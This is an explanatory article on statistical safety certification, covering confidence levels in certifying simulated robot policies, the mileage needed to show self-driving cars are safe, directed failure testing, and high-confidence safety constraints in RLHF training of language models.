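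The effect is probably real. Seven of the nine delayed settings passed, while all three undelayed settings in the same experiment failed. Delay also lowered the failure rate of the PPO policy, from 19.5 percent to 12.4 percent at five steps. A car that responds late earns less reward, perhaps because it covers less ground, and it may meet fewer hazards for the same reason. (GS and colleagues write that the policy is unreliable under delay, but their table of results shows the opposite.)

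### Ninety percent confidence shared over many settings

A deployed robot has imperfect sensors and motors, so the researchers repeated each test with noise added to the policy's observations and actions. They used three levels of each kind of noise, which made nine settings. To be 90 percent confident that every certificate in the group was correct, they required each test to meet the 98.9 percent level.

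Some of the other experiments had twelve or fifteen settings, which raised the confidence level for each test to 99.2 and 99.3 percent, respectively. GS and colleagues reused one set of episodes, with 460 failures, in groups of all three sizes, and the upper bound on the failure rate was 0.0510, 0.0513 or 0.0514 depending on the size of the group. Adding conditions to a group therefore makes each one harder to pass, even if the new conditions are unrelated to the old ones.

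As with the other union bounds, raising the overall confidence level reduces the number of allowed failures by less when many claims share it. Going from 90 to 99.9 percent lowers that number from 471 to 433 for one setting, and from 450 to about 420 for nine settings.

At the 98.9 percent level, similar settings often got different results on SafetyCar. One group used small disturbances with a strict cap on their size, which the researchers call adversarial. These are the failure counts for TRPO-Lagrangian, where 450 is the most that can pass:

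| Action disturbance | No sensor disturbance | Sensor 0.03 | Sensor 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 460 | **443 (pass)** | 473 |
| 0.03 | 480 | 482 | 458 |
| 0.06 | **449 (pass)** | 458 | 482 |

It would be strange for a car to be safe with a small sensor disturbance but unsafe with none or with a larger one. The failure counts show no sign that the disturbances affected the car. They average 465 with a standard deviation of about 15, which is less than the 21 that chance alone would produce. If the car fails 4.65 percent of the time in every setting, each test has about a one in four chance of passing, so one would expect about two passes in nine tests.

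The researchers use such grids to map an "operational design domain", their term for the range of conditions in which a policy is certified as safe. On SafetyCar, which settings are certified depends mostly on luck. A setting in another group was not certified after 451 failures. An operator who took the map literally might avoid conditions that are just as safe as the certified ones.

The nine settings in the table contain 90,000 episodes in total, enough to certify a 5 percent limit on their average failure rate at well above 99.9 percent confidence. This is a weaker claim than certifying each setting, because low failure rates in some settings could offset a high rate in another. But if the disturbances in deployment vary at random from episode to episode, the operator only needs to limit the average failure rate over that mixture, and can certify it with one large test that draws a new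 disturbance for each episode. The full confidence level then applies to one claim. If the robot might spend its whole working life under the worst setting, the operator needs a separate certificate for each setting, which takes more data.

The 90 percent guarantee also holds only within each group of settings, because GS and colleagues applied the union bound to each group separately. On SafetyCar, each policy went through seven groups. Each group has up to a 10 percent chance of including a false certificate, so the chance of at least one across all seven could be as high as 70 percent. Splitting the 10 percent across all 75 settings instead would reduce the number of failures allowed to about 435, and TRPO-Lagrangian would then lose at least three of its twelve certificates on this task.

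*Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes another way to allocate what it calls a "confidence budget". Its method is meant to certify how well a policy will do on tasks it has not yet faced. A tester samples some tasks and computes a lower bound on performance in each. The parameter β controls the risk that these bounds are wrong, and δ covers the risk that the sampled tasks are unrepresentative. The method calculates the probability that at least K of the bounds hold, and searches for the K that gives the strongest guarantee. It can therefore tolerate a few wrong bounds, which suits a claim about most tasks but not an operator who needs every certified setting to be safe.

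### Reward that no confidence level would recover

On SafetyPointGoal, the TRPO-Lagrangian policy earned 21.7 points on average and failed 287 times in 10,000 episodes. A single test at 99.9 percent confidence allows 433 failures, and the policy would pass even with an allowed error of one in a billion.

With a little noise added to the robot's actions, PPO and TRPO earned 26.5 and 27.0, about five points more than the certified policy, whose score the noise did not change. But PPO and TRPO failed in 10.9 and 12.1 percent of those episodes, more than twice the five percent limit, so the five-point difference is reward lost to the constraint.

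The same constraint reduces reward far more on other tasks. OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms*, the benchmark results for the software library that GS and colleagues used, reports average rewards on SafetyAnt of about 6,000 for PPO and TRPO and about 3,000 for TRPO-Lagrangian. On the car task, PPO and TRPO earn 33.4 and 36.6, and TRPO-Lagrangian earns 27.0. Ji and colleagues found a similar trade-off across six tasks with speed limits, where PPO-Lagrangian had 98 percent less cost and 45 percent less reward than PPO.

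Changing the definition of a failure also affects the bound much more than changing the confidence level. GS and colleagues recalculated their SafetyCar bounds for several cost budgets, using the group of capped disturbances. The upper bound, averaged over the nine settings, was 0.052 with the usual budget of 100 per episode, 0.023 with a budget of 250, 0.22 with 50, and 0.46 with 25. The training algorithm aimed for an average cost of 25, but a policy that achieves this average can still exceed 25 in a large share of episodes.

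Combining the two kinds of failure also determined the result. The TRPO-Lagrangian car exceeded its cost budget in 3.0 percent of episodes and left the task unfinished in 1.64 percent. With a separate 5 percent limit for each, it would have passed both tests easily, even at 99.9 percent confidence. But together those limits would allow a total failure rate of almost 10 percent.

### Why the reward certificates came out near −278

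The researchers also certified a minimum average reward for each policy. The TRPO-Lagrangian policy on SafetyPointGoal earned an average of 21.72 over 10,000 episodes, but its certificate guarantees an average of only −278.27 or more. This guarantee is valid but too low to help anyone decide whether to deploy the robot.

The certificate uses the Hoeffding bound. With 10,000 episodes at the 98.9 percent confidence level, its margin is 1.5 percent of the range of possible rewards. The margin here is 300, so the researchers must have assumed a range of 20,000.

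A range that wide makes more sense for SafetyAnt, where the certified policy earned 2,863 and a margin of 300 still left a guarantee of 2,563. Average rewards on the navigation tasks are in the tens. According to *Goal*, Safety-Gymnasium's documentation for the task, the robot earns reward for getting closer to the goal, loses it for moving away, and receives a bonus on arrival. The distance rewards for one goal add up to a constant times the net distance closed, so the robot cannot accumulate a large total by driving back and forth. An episode also lasts only 1,000 steps, which limits how many bonuses the robot can collect.

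Lowering the confidence level would not rescue the certificate. For a single test with the same assumed range, the guaranteed reward would be:

| Confidence | Margin | Guaranteed average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 118 | −96 |
| 90% | 215 | −193 |
| 95% | 245 | −223 |
| 99.9% | 372 | −350 |

The guarantee rises above zero only when the confidence level falls below 2.3 percent. Collecting more data is also impractical, because reducing the original margin from 300 points to one would take about 900 million episodes.

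Narrowing the reward range works much better. If the researchers could justify a range of 100 for SafetyPointGoal, the margin would shrink to 1.5 and the certificate would guarantee 20.2 points. Raising the overall confidence from 90 to 99.9 percent would then lower the guarantee by only about 0.6 points. Justifying a narrower range would require a firm limit on how low an episode's reward can go. High rewards are less of a problem because the tester can safely cap them, as Thomas and colleagues did with their weighted returns.

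GS and colleagues based their decisions on the failure rate alone, so the poor certificates led to no rejections here. A client who also required a certified average reward above zero would have had to reject every policy on both navigation tasks.

### One training run per policy

GS and colleagues trained each policy with a single random seed (the number that determines the random choices made during training). The 10,000 episodes therefore measure one policy precisely but provide very little information about the algorithm that produced it. On SafetyPointGoal, OmniSafe reports an average reward of 18.5 for TRPO-Lagrangian over several seeds, with a standard deviation of 3.8. That is not much smaller than the five points lost to the constraint in the single run.

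The SafetyAnt result shows how misleading a single training run can be. The PPO-Lagrangian policy exceeded a cost of 100 in about 80 percent of episodes, so its average cost must have been at least 80. OmniSafe reports an average of only 12 for the same algorithm, training length and target cost. A different seed might well have produced a policy that passed. This matters to an operator who plans to retrain, because the old policy's certificate does not cover the new one.

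All the results come from simulations reported in a preprint dated October 6, 2026. Ji and colleagues caution that findings in their environments may not carry over to complex real applications. Some tests by GS and colleagues suggest how large the difference could be. What they call a mild change to the layout of the SafetyCar environment raised the TRPO-Lagrangian policy's failure rate from 4.6 to 18.9 percent. On SafetyPointGoal, the certified policy had passed comfortably, but sensor noise at the 0.05 level raised its failure rate from 2.9 to 39 percent and cut its reward from 21.7 to 2.3.

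## Fatal crashes and other failures too rare to count

GS and colleagues could run 10,000 episodes per test because their robots were simulated, and their limit allowed one failure in twenty. On American roads, about one person dies for every 92 million miles driven. A developer who wants to show that self-driving cars do no worse has to drive real cars an enormous distance, and a higher confidence level increases that distance. Reward is lost in the meantime because people can't yet use the service and crashes happen that safer cars would have avoided.

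### Miles without a death

In the 2016 RAND study *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. They treated each mile as an episode that succeeds or fails and set the limit at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the US rate in 2013. By the no-failure formula, a fleet must drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that it meets this limit. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years.

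The same calculation gives the distances for higher confidence levels and for tests in which someone dies:

| Deaths during the test | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million miles | 423 million | 634 million |
| 1 | 435 million | 609 million | 847 million |
| 2 | 578 million | 771 million | 1,030 million |

A single death during the test adds 160 million miles to the distance required for 95 percent confidence, slightly more than raising the confidence level to 99 percent would add. If there are no deaths, raising the level from 95 to 99.9 percent increases the hundred-car fleet's driving time from 12.5 years to 29.

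Even a fleet much safer than human drivers could easily fail the shortest test, which allows no deaths. If the fleet's true death rate is a fifth of the human rate, its chance of passing is 55 percent at 95 percent confidence, 40 percent at 99 percent and 25 percent at 99.9 percent. To give this fleet at least a 90 percent chance of passing at 95 percent confidence, the developer needs a test of about 710 million miles that allows up to three deaths. At 99.9 percent confidence, the developer needs about 1.7 billion miles and a limit of six deaths.

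The type of crash counted affects the required mileage far more than the confidence level does. Kalra and Paddock give a human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. A fleet can show with 95 percent confidence that its rate is no higher by driving 3.9 million miles without an injury. At 99.9 percent confidence it would need 9 million miles, about a thirtieth of what the death rate requires at 95 percent.

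### Showing that the cars are better

A certificate of "no worse than human drivers" doesn't show how much better the cars are. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating a death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles to within 20 percent, at 95 percent confidence, would take 8.8 billion miles. If a fleet's true death rate is 20 percent below the human one, showing that it is lower takes about 5 billion miles, and a test of that length would fail half the time. An 80 percent chance of passing takes 11 billion miles. For a fleet that is only 5 percent better, the same chance takes 215 billion miles, or nearly 10,000 years of driving for the hundred-car fleet.

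The formula that gives 11 billion miles would give 28 billion at 99.9 percent confidence. Both figures are a little low because the formula has the same weakness as the Wald interval, and a more careful calculation gives about 13 and 34 billion. A larger true improvement shortens the test much more than a lower confidence level does. A fleet with half the human death rate would have to drive about 1.8 billion miles for an 80 percent chance of passing at 95 percent confidence.

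The limit can also be set differently. Kalra and Paddock mention a "non-inferiority" test, which requires only that the cars be at most slightly worse than human drivers. If the rule allowed a death rate up to 20 percent above the human rate, a fleet whose true rate was 20 percent below it could pass with roughly a quarter of the miles.

All these distances assume that the human death rate is known exactly and stays constant. It fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so a fleet that takes decades to complete a test may only show that it is safer than human drivers were when the test began.

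### What the driverless miles show so far

Testing can now go faster than the hundred-car fleet suggests. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had driven 220.6 million miles without a human driver by March 2026. Its cars drove another 50 million in the next three months, bringing the total to 271.3 million by the end of June, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*. That is just short of the 275 million miles in RAND's calculation.

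Waymo compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with an estimate of the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, excluding freeways. In the data to March, crashes with a serious injury or a death were 94 percent less frequent than estimated for human drivers. Crashes with any injury and crashes in which an airbag deployed were each 82 percent less frequent. All three differences are statistically significant at 95 percent confidence. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports that an earlier peer-reviewed study of 56 million of these miles found 85 percent fewer serious injuries.

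The evidence is weaker for some kinds of crash. Waymo's cars had eight head-on collisions with an airbag deployment, compared with 11 expected for human drivers, and 17 secondary crashes, compared with 25. Neither difference is statistically significant. For rear-end collisions, the count was 28 compared with 48, a difference that is significant at 99 percent confidence and borderline at 99.9 percent.

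The published rates imply only three serious crashes for Waymo in total, compared with about 50 for human drivers. For each area, the table gives the highest confidence level at which the count supports the claim that Waymo is no worse than human drivers, assuming the human rate is exactly right.

| Area | Million miles | Serious crashes expected of humans | Waymo's serious crashes | Highest confidence |
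|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 67.1 | 29 | 2 | over 99.99% |
| Phoenix | 80.6 | 9.5 | 1 | 99.9% |
| Los Angeles | 51.8 | 7.8 | 0 | over 99.9% |
| Austin | 15.8 | 2.7 | 0 | 93% |
| Atlanta | 5.4 | 1.2 | 0 | 71% |

Waymo has had no serious crashes in Austin or Atlanta, but neither record would pass at 95 percent confidence, because human drivers would also have had very few over the same distance. In Atlanta, Waymo reports statistically clear reductions of 86 percent in injury crashes and 94 percent in airbag crashes. A city that based its safety limit on those measures could certify the service now, while one that based it on serious injuries would have to wait.

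Across all five areas, the confidence level makes little difference. With three serious crashes where 50 were expected, the data support a reduction in serious crashes of at least 85 percent at 95 percent confidence and at least 74 percent at 99.9 percent confidence.

Waymo counts deaths only within "serious injury or worse", and Clubic notes that the company hasn't driven enough miles to separate them out. At 95 percent confidence, the data to March put the upper limit on the rate of fatal crashes at 1.4 per 100 million miles if none of the three serious crashes was fatal, and at 3.5 if all three were. Both limits are above the national death rate, though that rate is only a rough comparison because it includes freeways and country roads.

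At its spring 2026 pace, Waymo would have passed 275 million miles within about a week. It would reach the 423 million miles needed for 99 percent confidence around March 2027 and the 634 million needed for 99.9 percent in spring 2028. Those dates apply only if nobody dies in a crash involving one of its cars, and each death would delay them by most of a year or more.

### The human benchmark matters more than the confidence level

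The claim about injury crashes rests on 156 crashes, so the sampling error is small. Raising the confidence from 95 to 99.9 percent lowers the guaranteed reduction only from 79 to 77 percent. But Waymo adjusts the human rate upwards, because an estimated 32 percent of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without this correction, the estimated reduction would fall from 82 to 73 percent. The correction is reasonable, but the company says it can't easily calculate a confidence interval for it, and the true share of unreported crashes may differ from city to city.

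The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American car insurers, compared about 50 million driverless miles with 222 billion human ones, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*. Operators of self-driving cars must report scrapes that an ordinary driver would ignore, so the researchers judged which of 736 reported automated-vehicle crashes were serious enough for a person to have called the police. Only 22 percent were. On that basis, Waymo had 68 percent fewer crashes than human drivers and 81 percent fewer with injuries. Counting every report would have made the automated vehicles' crash rate four and a half times as high. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 4 percent above the human rate, though the sample was small.

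This supports Waymo's figures, since the institute created its own human benchmark and got nearly the same result for injuries. But the institute still relied on mileage that Waymo publishes voluntarily, and other companies don't publish theirs.

Some critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) argue that comparing new cars full of sensors with the average human-driven car, which may be old and have a distracted driver, mostly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. If so, the fair comparison is with a human driving a new car, which sets a stricter limit on the crash rate. A fleet that passed easily at 99.9 percent confidence against the average driver could fail at 95 percent against a human in a new car.

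### The cost of waiting

Suppose a regulator lets Waymo's fleet run at its spring 2026 pace but forbids a second fleet of the same size until the evidence on deaths reaches the required confidence. Requiring 99.9 percent confidence instead of 95 percent would delay the second fleet by another 21 months, in which it would have driven about 359 million miles. By Waymo's own figures, those miles would have had about 1,150 fewer injury crashes than the human driving they replaced, including about 76 fewer with a serious injury or a death. This estimate assumes that crashes would fall by as much on new streets, but the loss is large even if the true figure is half that.

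In practice, concerns unrelated to statistics may be holding the service back. Infobae reports that officials in some of the largest American cities are reluctant because of traffic disruption and lost driving jobs, which no confidence level would address.

RAND's better-known estimate of the lives lost by waiting concerns a different requirement, how safe the cars must be. *The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Kalra and David Groves, models 500 possible futures for self-driving cars. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of them. In one, consumers can buy the cars in 2020, when they are 10 percent safer than the average driver, and the cars improve to about 90 percent safer by 2035. They save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect, and they save 580,000 lives by 2070. Early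 introduction saved more lives in the long run in every scenario, and also in the short run in most.

In the model, the half a million lives are lost because of a stricter safety limit. The model takes the cars' safety at each date as known, so it has no confidence level to vary, and the study treats how to prove a given level of safety as a separate, unanswered question. Citing the study against a 99.9 percent confidence requirement therefore applies it to something it didn't test. It does support the more general claim that delay does great harm. That conclusion assumes that the cars learn faster when more of them are on the road, and Kalra warns that public anger over an early crash could stop the industry altogether.

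Kalra (2017), in *Challenges and Approaches to Realizing Autonomous Vehicle Safety and Mobility Benefits*, her testimony to a congressional subcommittee, suggested that the government reduce the loss by first exempting a small number of cars from the normal vehicle standards, then raising the cap once they had proved safe in use. The cap at the time was 2,500 vehicles a year per exemption. At Waymo's recent mileage of about 50,000 miles per car per year, 2,500 cars would need 2.2 years without a death for 95 percent confidence and 5 years for 99.9 percent. A fleet only as safe as human drivers would cause about three deaths during the shorter test and seven during the longer one, but human drivers would cause as many over the same distance, so the trial would add risk only if the cars were worse than human drivers.

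### Looking for failures where they are likely

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers need other kinds of evidence, such as simulation and accelerated testing. Random testing in a simulator has the same difficulty on a smaller scale, because most episodes are easy and reveal almost nothing. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated humanoid to stay standing from random poses. After roughly 275,000 training episodes, it fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A random test of another 275,000 episodes would have about an 8 percent chance of producing no falls.

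The researchers, who worked at DeepMind, used a second neural network to predict which starting positions were dangerous. The final humanoid fell too rarely to provide examples, so they took them from earlier in its training, when it was clumsier. This works if the weaker versions fail in similar ways to the final one. The method then estimates the failure rate as follows:

1. Train the predictor to give a failure probability f(x) for each starting position x.
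2. Draw starting positions at random from the ordinary distribution, and keep each one with probability √f(x). This takes almost no computing, because the simulator doesn't run yet.
3. Run the agent from the positions that remain.
4. Count each failure as 1/√f(x) instead of 1, take the average over all the runs, and multiply it by the average of √f(x) over ordinary starting positions.

A position with a predicted failure probability of 1 in 100 has a 10 percent chance of being kept, and one with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has a 1 percent chance. Relative to how common they are, the agent therefore faces positions of the first kind ten times as often, and each failure there counts a tenth as much as a failure in the second kind. This is importance sampling again. In the advertising data, the weights came from an old policy that the bank couldn't change, and a few enormous weights ruined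 the estimate. The tester can choose the sampling distribution to keep the estimate stable, and using the square root of the predicted failure probability is the best choice when the predictions are exactly right.

Uesato and colleagues tried the method on the humanoid and on a simulated racing car that must not hit a wall:

| Task | Goal | Random episodes | Directed episodes | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
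| Racing car | Find one failure | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Humanoid | Find one failure | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |
| Racing car | Estimate the failure rate | 11,000 | 750 | 14 times |
| Humanoid | Estimate the failure rate | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34 times |

The first two rows are medians over five agents, and the search in those rows picks the most dangerous of many random starting positions. In the last two rows, the goal was to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three 95 percent of the time. The savings are smaller there because one bad starting position proves that an agent can fail, but an estimate of the rate has to account for every way of failing.

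With random testing, estimating the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three takes about five expected failures at 95 percent confidence and about 15 at 99.9 percent. The higher confidence level requires 1.6 million episodes, roughly three times as many as the lower one. If the number of episodes needed by the directed method grows at the same rate, it would need about 50,000 at 99.9 percent, a tenth of what random testing needs at 95 percent.

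Better estimates also help a developer submit the right policy. Of 50 versions of the humanoid from different stages of training, 36 had still never fallen after 500,000 random episodes, so the tester had no basis for choosing among them. The directed method's choice was more than three times as reliable as the random method's, and it wasn't the last version, because reliability went up and down during training. A more reliable policy is more likely to pass. In the shortest failure-free test at 99.9 percent confidence, cutting a policy's failure rate from 30 to 10 percent of the limit raises its chance of passing from 13 to 50 percent.

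### When a directed test supports a certificate

The 95 percent in these experiments is a measured success rate. Uesato and colleagues repeated each evaluation many times and compared the results with a true rate they had established from millions of random episodes. An operator with a new policy has only one evaluation and doesn't know the true rate, so they need a bound on it.

A bound for a failure-free directed test is easy to derive. Let w be the largest weight of any starting position where the agent can fail, meaning how common the position is in ordinary use divided by how common it is in the test. If the true failure rate is p, each directed episode fails with probability at least p/w. The test therefore needs about

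n ≈ w · ln(1/δ) / p*

episodes, which is w times the ordinary requirement. Suppose that 1 percent of starting positions are hard and the tester uses only those. Then w is 0.01, and a limit of 1 failure in 10,000 takes 299 episodes at 95 percent confidence instead of 29,956, and 688 at 99.9 percent instead of 69,075.

This bound holds only if the agent never fails from the other 99 percent of positions. The weights average 1 over the test, so a tester who samples some positions more than usual must sample others less, and those have weights above 1. A directed test that finds no failures therefore needs at least as many episodes as a random one, unless the tester has some reason from outside the test to rule out failures from the undersampled positions.

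A wrong prediction can make an agent look much safer than it is. Suppose the tester runs 990 episodes from the hard positions and 10 from the easy ones. The agent fails once in 100 hard episodes, but also once in 1,000 easy ones, which the predictor missed. The 10 easy episodes will almost certainly go well, and the estimate will be about 1 in 10,000 when the true rate is eleven times higher. The standard error computed from the same data would also be far too small, so widening the interval from 95 to 99.9 percent confidence wouldn't help.

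Uesato and colleagues recognize this danger. They note that a predictor trained on weaker agents usually predicts too many failures, and for the humanoid they used one that raises its predictions for unfamiliar positions. They also suggest running random and directed tests side by side. If half the episodes are random, no weight can exceed 2, so certification takes at most twice the usual number of episodes, about 60,000 for a limit of 1 in 10,000 at 95 percent confidence and 138,000 at 99.9 percent. But the operator discovers most bad policies early, before running all these episodes.

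The Clopper–Pearson bound doesn't apply when failures have different weights, so the tester needs a bound that uses a known maximum weight. The predictor must never give a probability of zero to a position where the agent could fail, and it must stay fixed during the test. If the tester retrains it on the failures found so far, the episodes are no longer independent, and the tester needs a bound designed for that.

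For a car on real roads, the frequency of each situation is the hardest thing to establish. The method assumes that the tester can draw from the ordinary distribution at will, which is true of poses in a simulator. If a tester believes that a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van once in 10,000 trips and the real frequency is once in 1,000, the contribution of those failures to the estimate will be ten times too low at every confidence level.

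## Language models trained under a limit on harm

A developer can collect thousands of answers from a language model in a few hours, far faster than it could collect test episodes from a car. Judging the answers is harder because people can't read enough of them, so developers train a second model to score each answer for harm. A certificate based on those scores can be wrong about real harm at any confidence level, because the second model can misjudge answers.

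*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* calls its method HC-RLHF. The policy is the language model, and an episode is one prompt and one answer. The method builds on Safe RLHF, in which people compare pairs of answers and judge separately which is more helpful and which is more harmful. The helpfulness judgements train a reward model, and the harm judgements train a cost model. Safe RLHF then maximizes reward while trying to keep the average cost at or below a limit τ, usually zero, but it doesn't test whether it succeeded. HC-RLHF adds a test by following the same procedure of splitting, searching and testing as on Mountain Car. The search maximizes reward under a deliberately pessimistic limit:

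average cost + K(δ) · s ≤ τ

Here, s is the standard deviation of the costs, and K(δ) grows with the confidence level. The trained model then answers 4,000 prompts kept out of training, the cost model scores the answers, and Student's t-test gives the upper bound on the average cost.

(As printed, the algorithm compares the bound with zero whatever τ is, which is right only when τ is zero.)

### The margin at higher confidence levels

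The researchers used δ = 0.1, or 90 percent confidence, in all their experiments. They don't report s, so the table gives the margins for other levels as multiples of it. The test margin is t/√4,000, where t is the usual multiplier. The training margin follows their formula

K(δ) = 4t/√B + 2t/√4,000

where B is the number of answers in each training step. The table takes B to be 128, or 32 answers on each of four processors.

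| Confidence | Margin in the final test | Margin during training |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.020 | 0.50 |
| 95% | 0.026 | 0.64 |
| 99% | 0.037 | 0.91 |
| 99.9% | 0.049 | 1.21 |

If s were 10 points, raising the confidence from 90 to 99.9 percent would widen the test margin from 0.2 to 0.5 points and the training margin from 5 to 12 points. For comparison, the researchers tried limits from 0 to −12.

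The training margin is about 25 times as wide as the test margin, so a model that satisfies the pessimistic limit at 90 percent confidence should easily pass the final test at 99.9 percent. A developer could require 99.9 percent in the test, leave K at its 90 percent value, and lose almost no reward. The formula raises K along with the test's confidence level, which could reduce helpfulness considerably, but the guarantee depends only on the final test. The researchers chose the multipliers 4 and 2 because those values balanced safety and helpfulness well in practice.

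The paper's appendix gives the Hoeffding bound as an alternative to the t-test. With 4,000 answers, the bound's margin is 1.7 percent of the range of possible costs at 90 percent confidence and 2.9 percent at 99.9 percent. A cost model's scores have no natural range, so the developer would have to cap them before using the bound.

### Results against Safe RLHF

The researchers trained three small models, Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2-3B. The cost model classified 97 to 99 percent of the HC-RLHF versions' answers as harmless. When the HC-RLHF and Safe RLHF answers were both harmless, the reward model scored the HC-RLHF answer higher 70 percent of the time for Llama and 92 percent for Qwen2.5.

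These scores come from the same reward and cost models that guided the training, so they may flatter the result. The researchers also asked GPT-4o-mini, a model from OpenAI, to compare answers to 100 new prompts. HC-RLHF beat the starting model on 81 to 87 percent of them. Its lead over Safe RLHF was smaller:

| Model | Judged on | HC-RLHF better | Tie | Safe RLHF better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B | Helpfulness | 55% | 15% | 30% |
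| Llama 3.2-3B | Harmlessness | 46% | 25% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Helpfulness | 57% | 14% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Harmlessness | 49% | 18% | 33% |

With so few prompts, a simple test that ignores ties supports the leads in helpfulness at 99 percent confidence, but the leads in harmlessness at only about 95 percent.

The method with the stricter limit unexpectedly produced the more helpful answers. Tightening a limit can't raise a model's highest possible average reward, so the gain must come from differences in how the training went, or from chance. The comparison therefore doesn't measure how much requiring higher confidence reduces reward. The researchers also tested five values of the limit τ, with one trial at each. HC-RLHF met all five limits, while Safe RLHF failed at −9 and −12. However, they report only whether each model met the limit, not how helpful it was.

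The guarantee was checked by training the smallest model 30 times on resampled sets of 1,000 examples. Every candidate passed the safety test and was safe on a large held-out set. Thirty trials without a failure give 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 9.5 percent, only just under the 10 percent that δ = 0.1 allows. Checking a 99.9 percent guarantee in the same way would take 2,995 training runs without a failure. Because every candidate was safe, the trials also didn't show whether the test would reject an unsafe model. The Mountain Car results may have the same weakness.

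### A low average cost and the rate of harmful answers

The certificate covers the cost model's average score. Suppose one language model scores −3 on every answer, while a second scores −3.2 on 99 answers in 100 and +17 on the other. Their averages are almost identical, so both could be certified at 99.9 percent confidence against the same limit, but the second gives a seriously harmful answer to one prompt in 100.

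Even the pessimistic training limit implies little about the rate. At 90 percent confidence with τ = 0, the method requires the average cost to be half a standard deviation below zero. With an average at that level, 31 percent of answers would score above zero if the costs follow a bell curve, and the share could reach 80 percent for the least favorable distribution. The models in the experiments did far better, but the certificate doesn't guarantee that.

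The same 4,000 answers could have supported a certificate on the rate of harmful answers. If 40 of them scored as harmful, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on that rate would be about 1.2 percent at 90 percent confidence and 1.6 percent at 99.9 percent. Rates this low may still be too high for a widely used model. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates harm in deployment by multiplying the failure rate by the number of queries, so a rate of 1 percent means 10,000 harmful answers per million queries. The paper adds that models with similar benchmark scores can differ tenfold in expected failures.

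*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, changes the safety claim rather than the confidence level. It compares the whole distribution of costs with that of the starting model, and its constraint contains no δ. A developer can give extra weight to the worst answers. In tests on Qwen2.5-3B, the version that counted only the highest costs gave harmless answers 97 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent for Safe RLHF. Its average cost was higher, however, so Safe RLHF would have done better on a test of average cost despite giving harmful answers more often. The extra safety reduced reward in these tests, since the reward model scored Safe RLHF's answers higher more than half the time.

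*Conformal Policy Control* also has no δ and directly limits an expected loss, such as the rate of harmful answers. It takes a known safe policy and a more aggressive one, and uses data from the safe policy to cap how much more likely the deployed policy can be than the safe one to give any particular answer. It guarantees that the expected loss on the next answer, averaged over random draws of the data, is at most a chosen tolerance α. With α = 5 percent, a procedure could meet this guarantee with a failure rate of 1 percent nine times out of ten and 41 percent the tenth time. Requiring 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is at most 5 percent would rule that out. In one experiment on designing biological molecules, moderate risk limits improved performance because the algorithm wasted fewer attempts on infeasible designs.

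### Errors in the cost model

HC-RLHF's proof uses the cost model's scores as the measure of harm, so δ doesn't cover scoring errors, and more test prompts wouldn't fix them. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), which proposes a rival method, tested the original Safe RLHF cost model on 450 prompts designed to separate real danger from alarming words. The cost model misclassified most of the benign prompts. Such errors reduce reward because training steers the language model away from harmless, useful answers. Scoring harmful answers as harmless would make the certificate false.

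HC-RLHF's certificate that the average cost score is below zero is also hard to interpret without checking the scores against human judgements, because nothing in the training objective makes zero the boundary between harmless and harmful. The cost model learns only from which of two answers is more harmful, so adding 5 to every score would fit the data equally well. Safe RLHF's training includes extra terms that raise the scores of harmful answers and lower those of harmless ones, but HC-RLHF leaves these terms out.

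Could the guarantee cover these errors too? *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) includes a bound on the cost model's error for every prompt and answer. The main part of its margin is proportional to

(e^C + e^(−C) + 2) · √( number of prompt–answer pairs + ln(8/δ) )

where C is the largest possible cost. With a million pairs, raising the confidence from 95 to 99.9 percent changes the sum under the root from 1,000,005 to 1,000,009. If costs can reach 10, the factor in front is about 22,000. As in the five-by-five grid, the guarantee covers so much that the confidence level hardly matters, and the margin is far too wide to use. Tse, Thomas and Niekum (2025), in *High-Confidence Policy Improvement from Human Feedback*, tackle the related problem of guaranteeing a policy's performance from human preferences when nobody knows the true reward function.

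### Forecasting rare answers from a small test

Suppose the developer can reliably recognize a harmful answer and wants to know whether any of the next 100,000 queries will produce one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to answer such questions from as few as 100 test queries. A query that produced a harmless answer once might produce a harmful one if repeated, so they use the chance of this, which they call the query's elicitation probability. When the harmful answer is a specific sentence, a developer can calculate this probability from the model's word probabilities, even if it is one in a billion.

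The method works as follows:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each test query.
2. Convert it to a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to the much smaller shares that matter in deployment.

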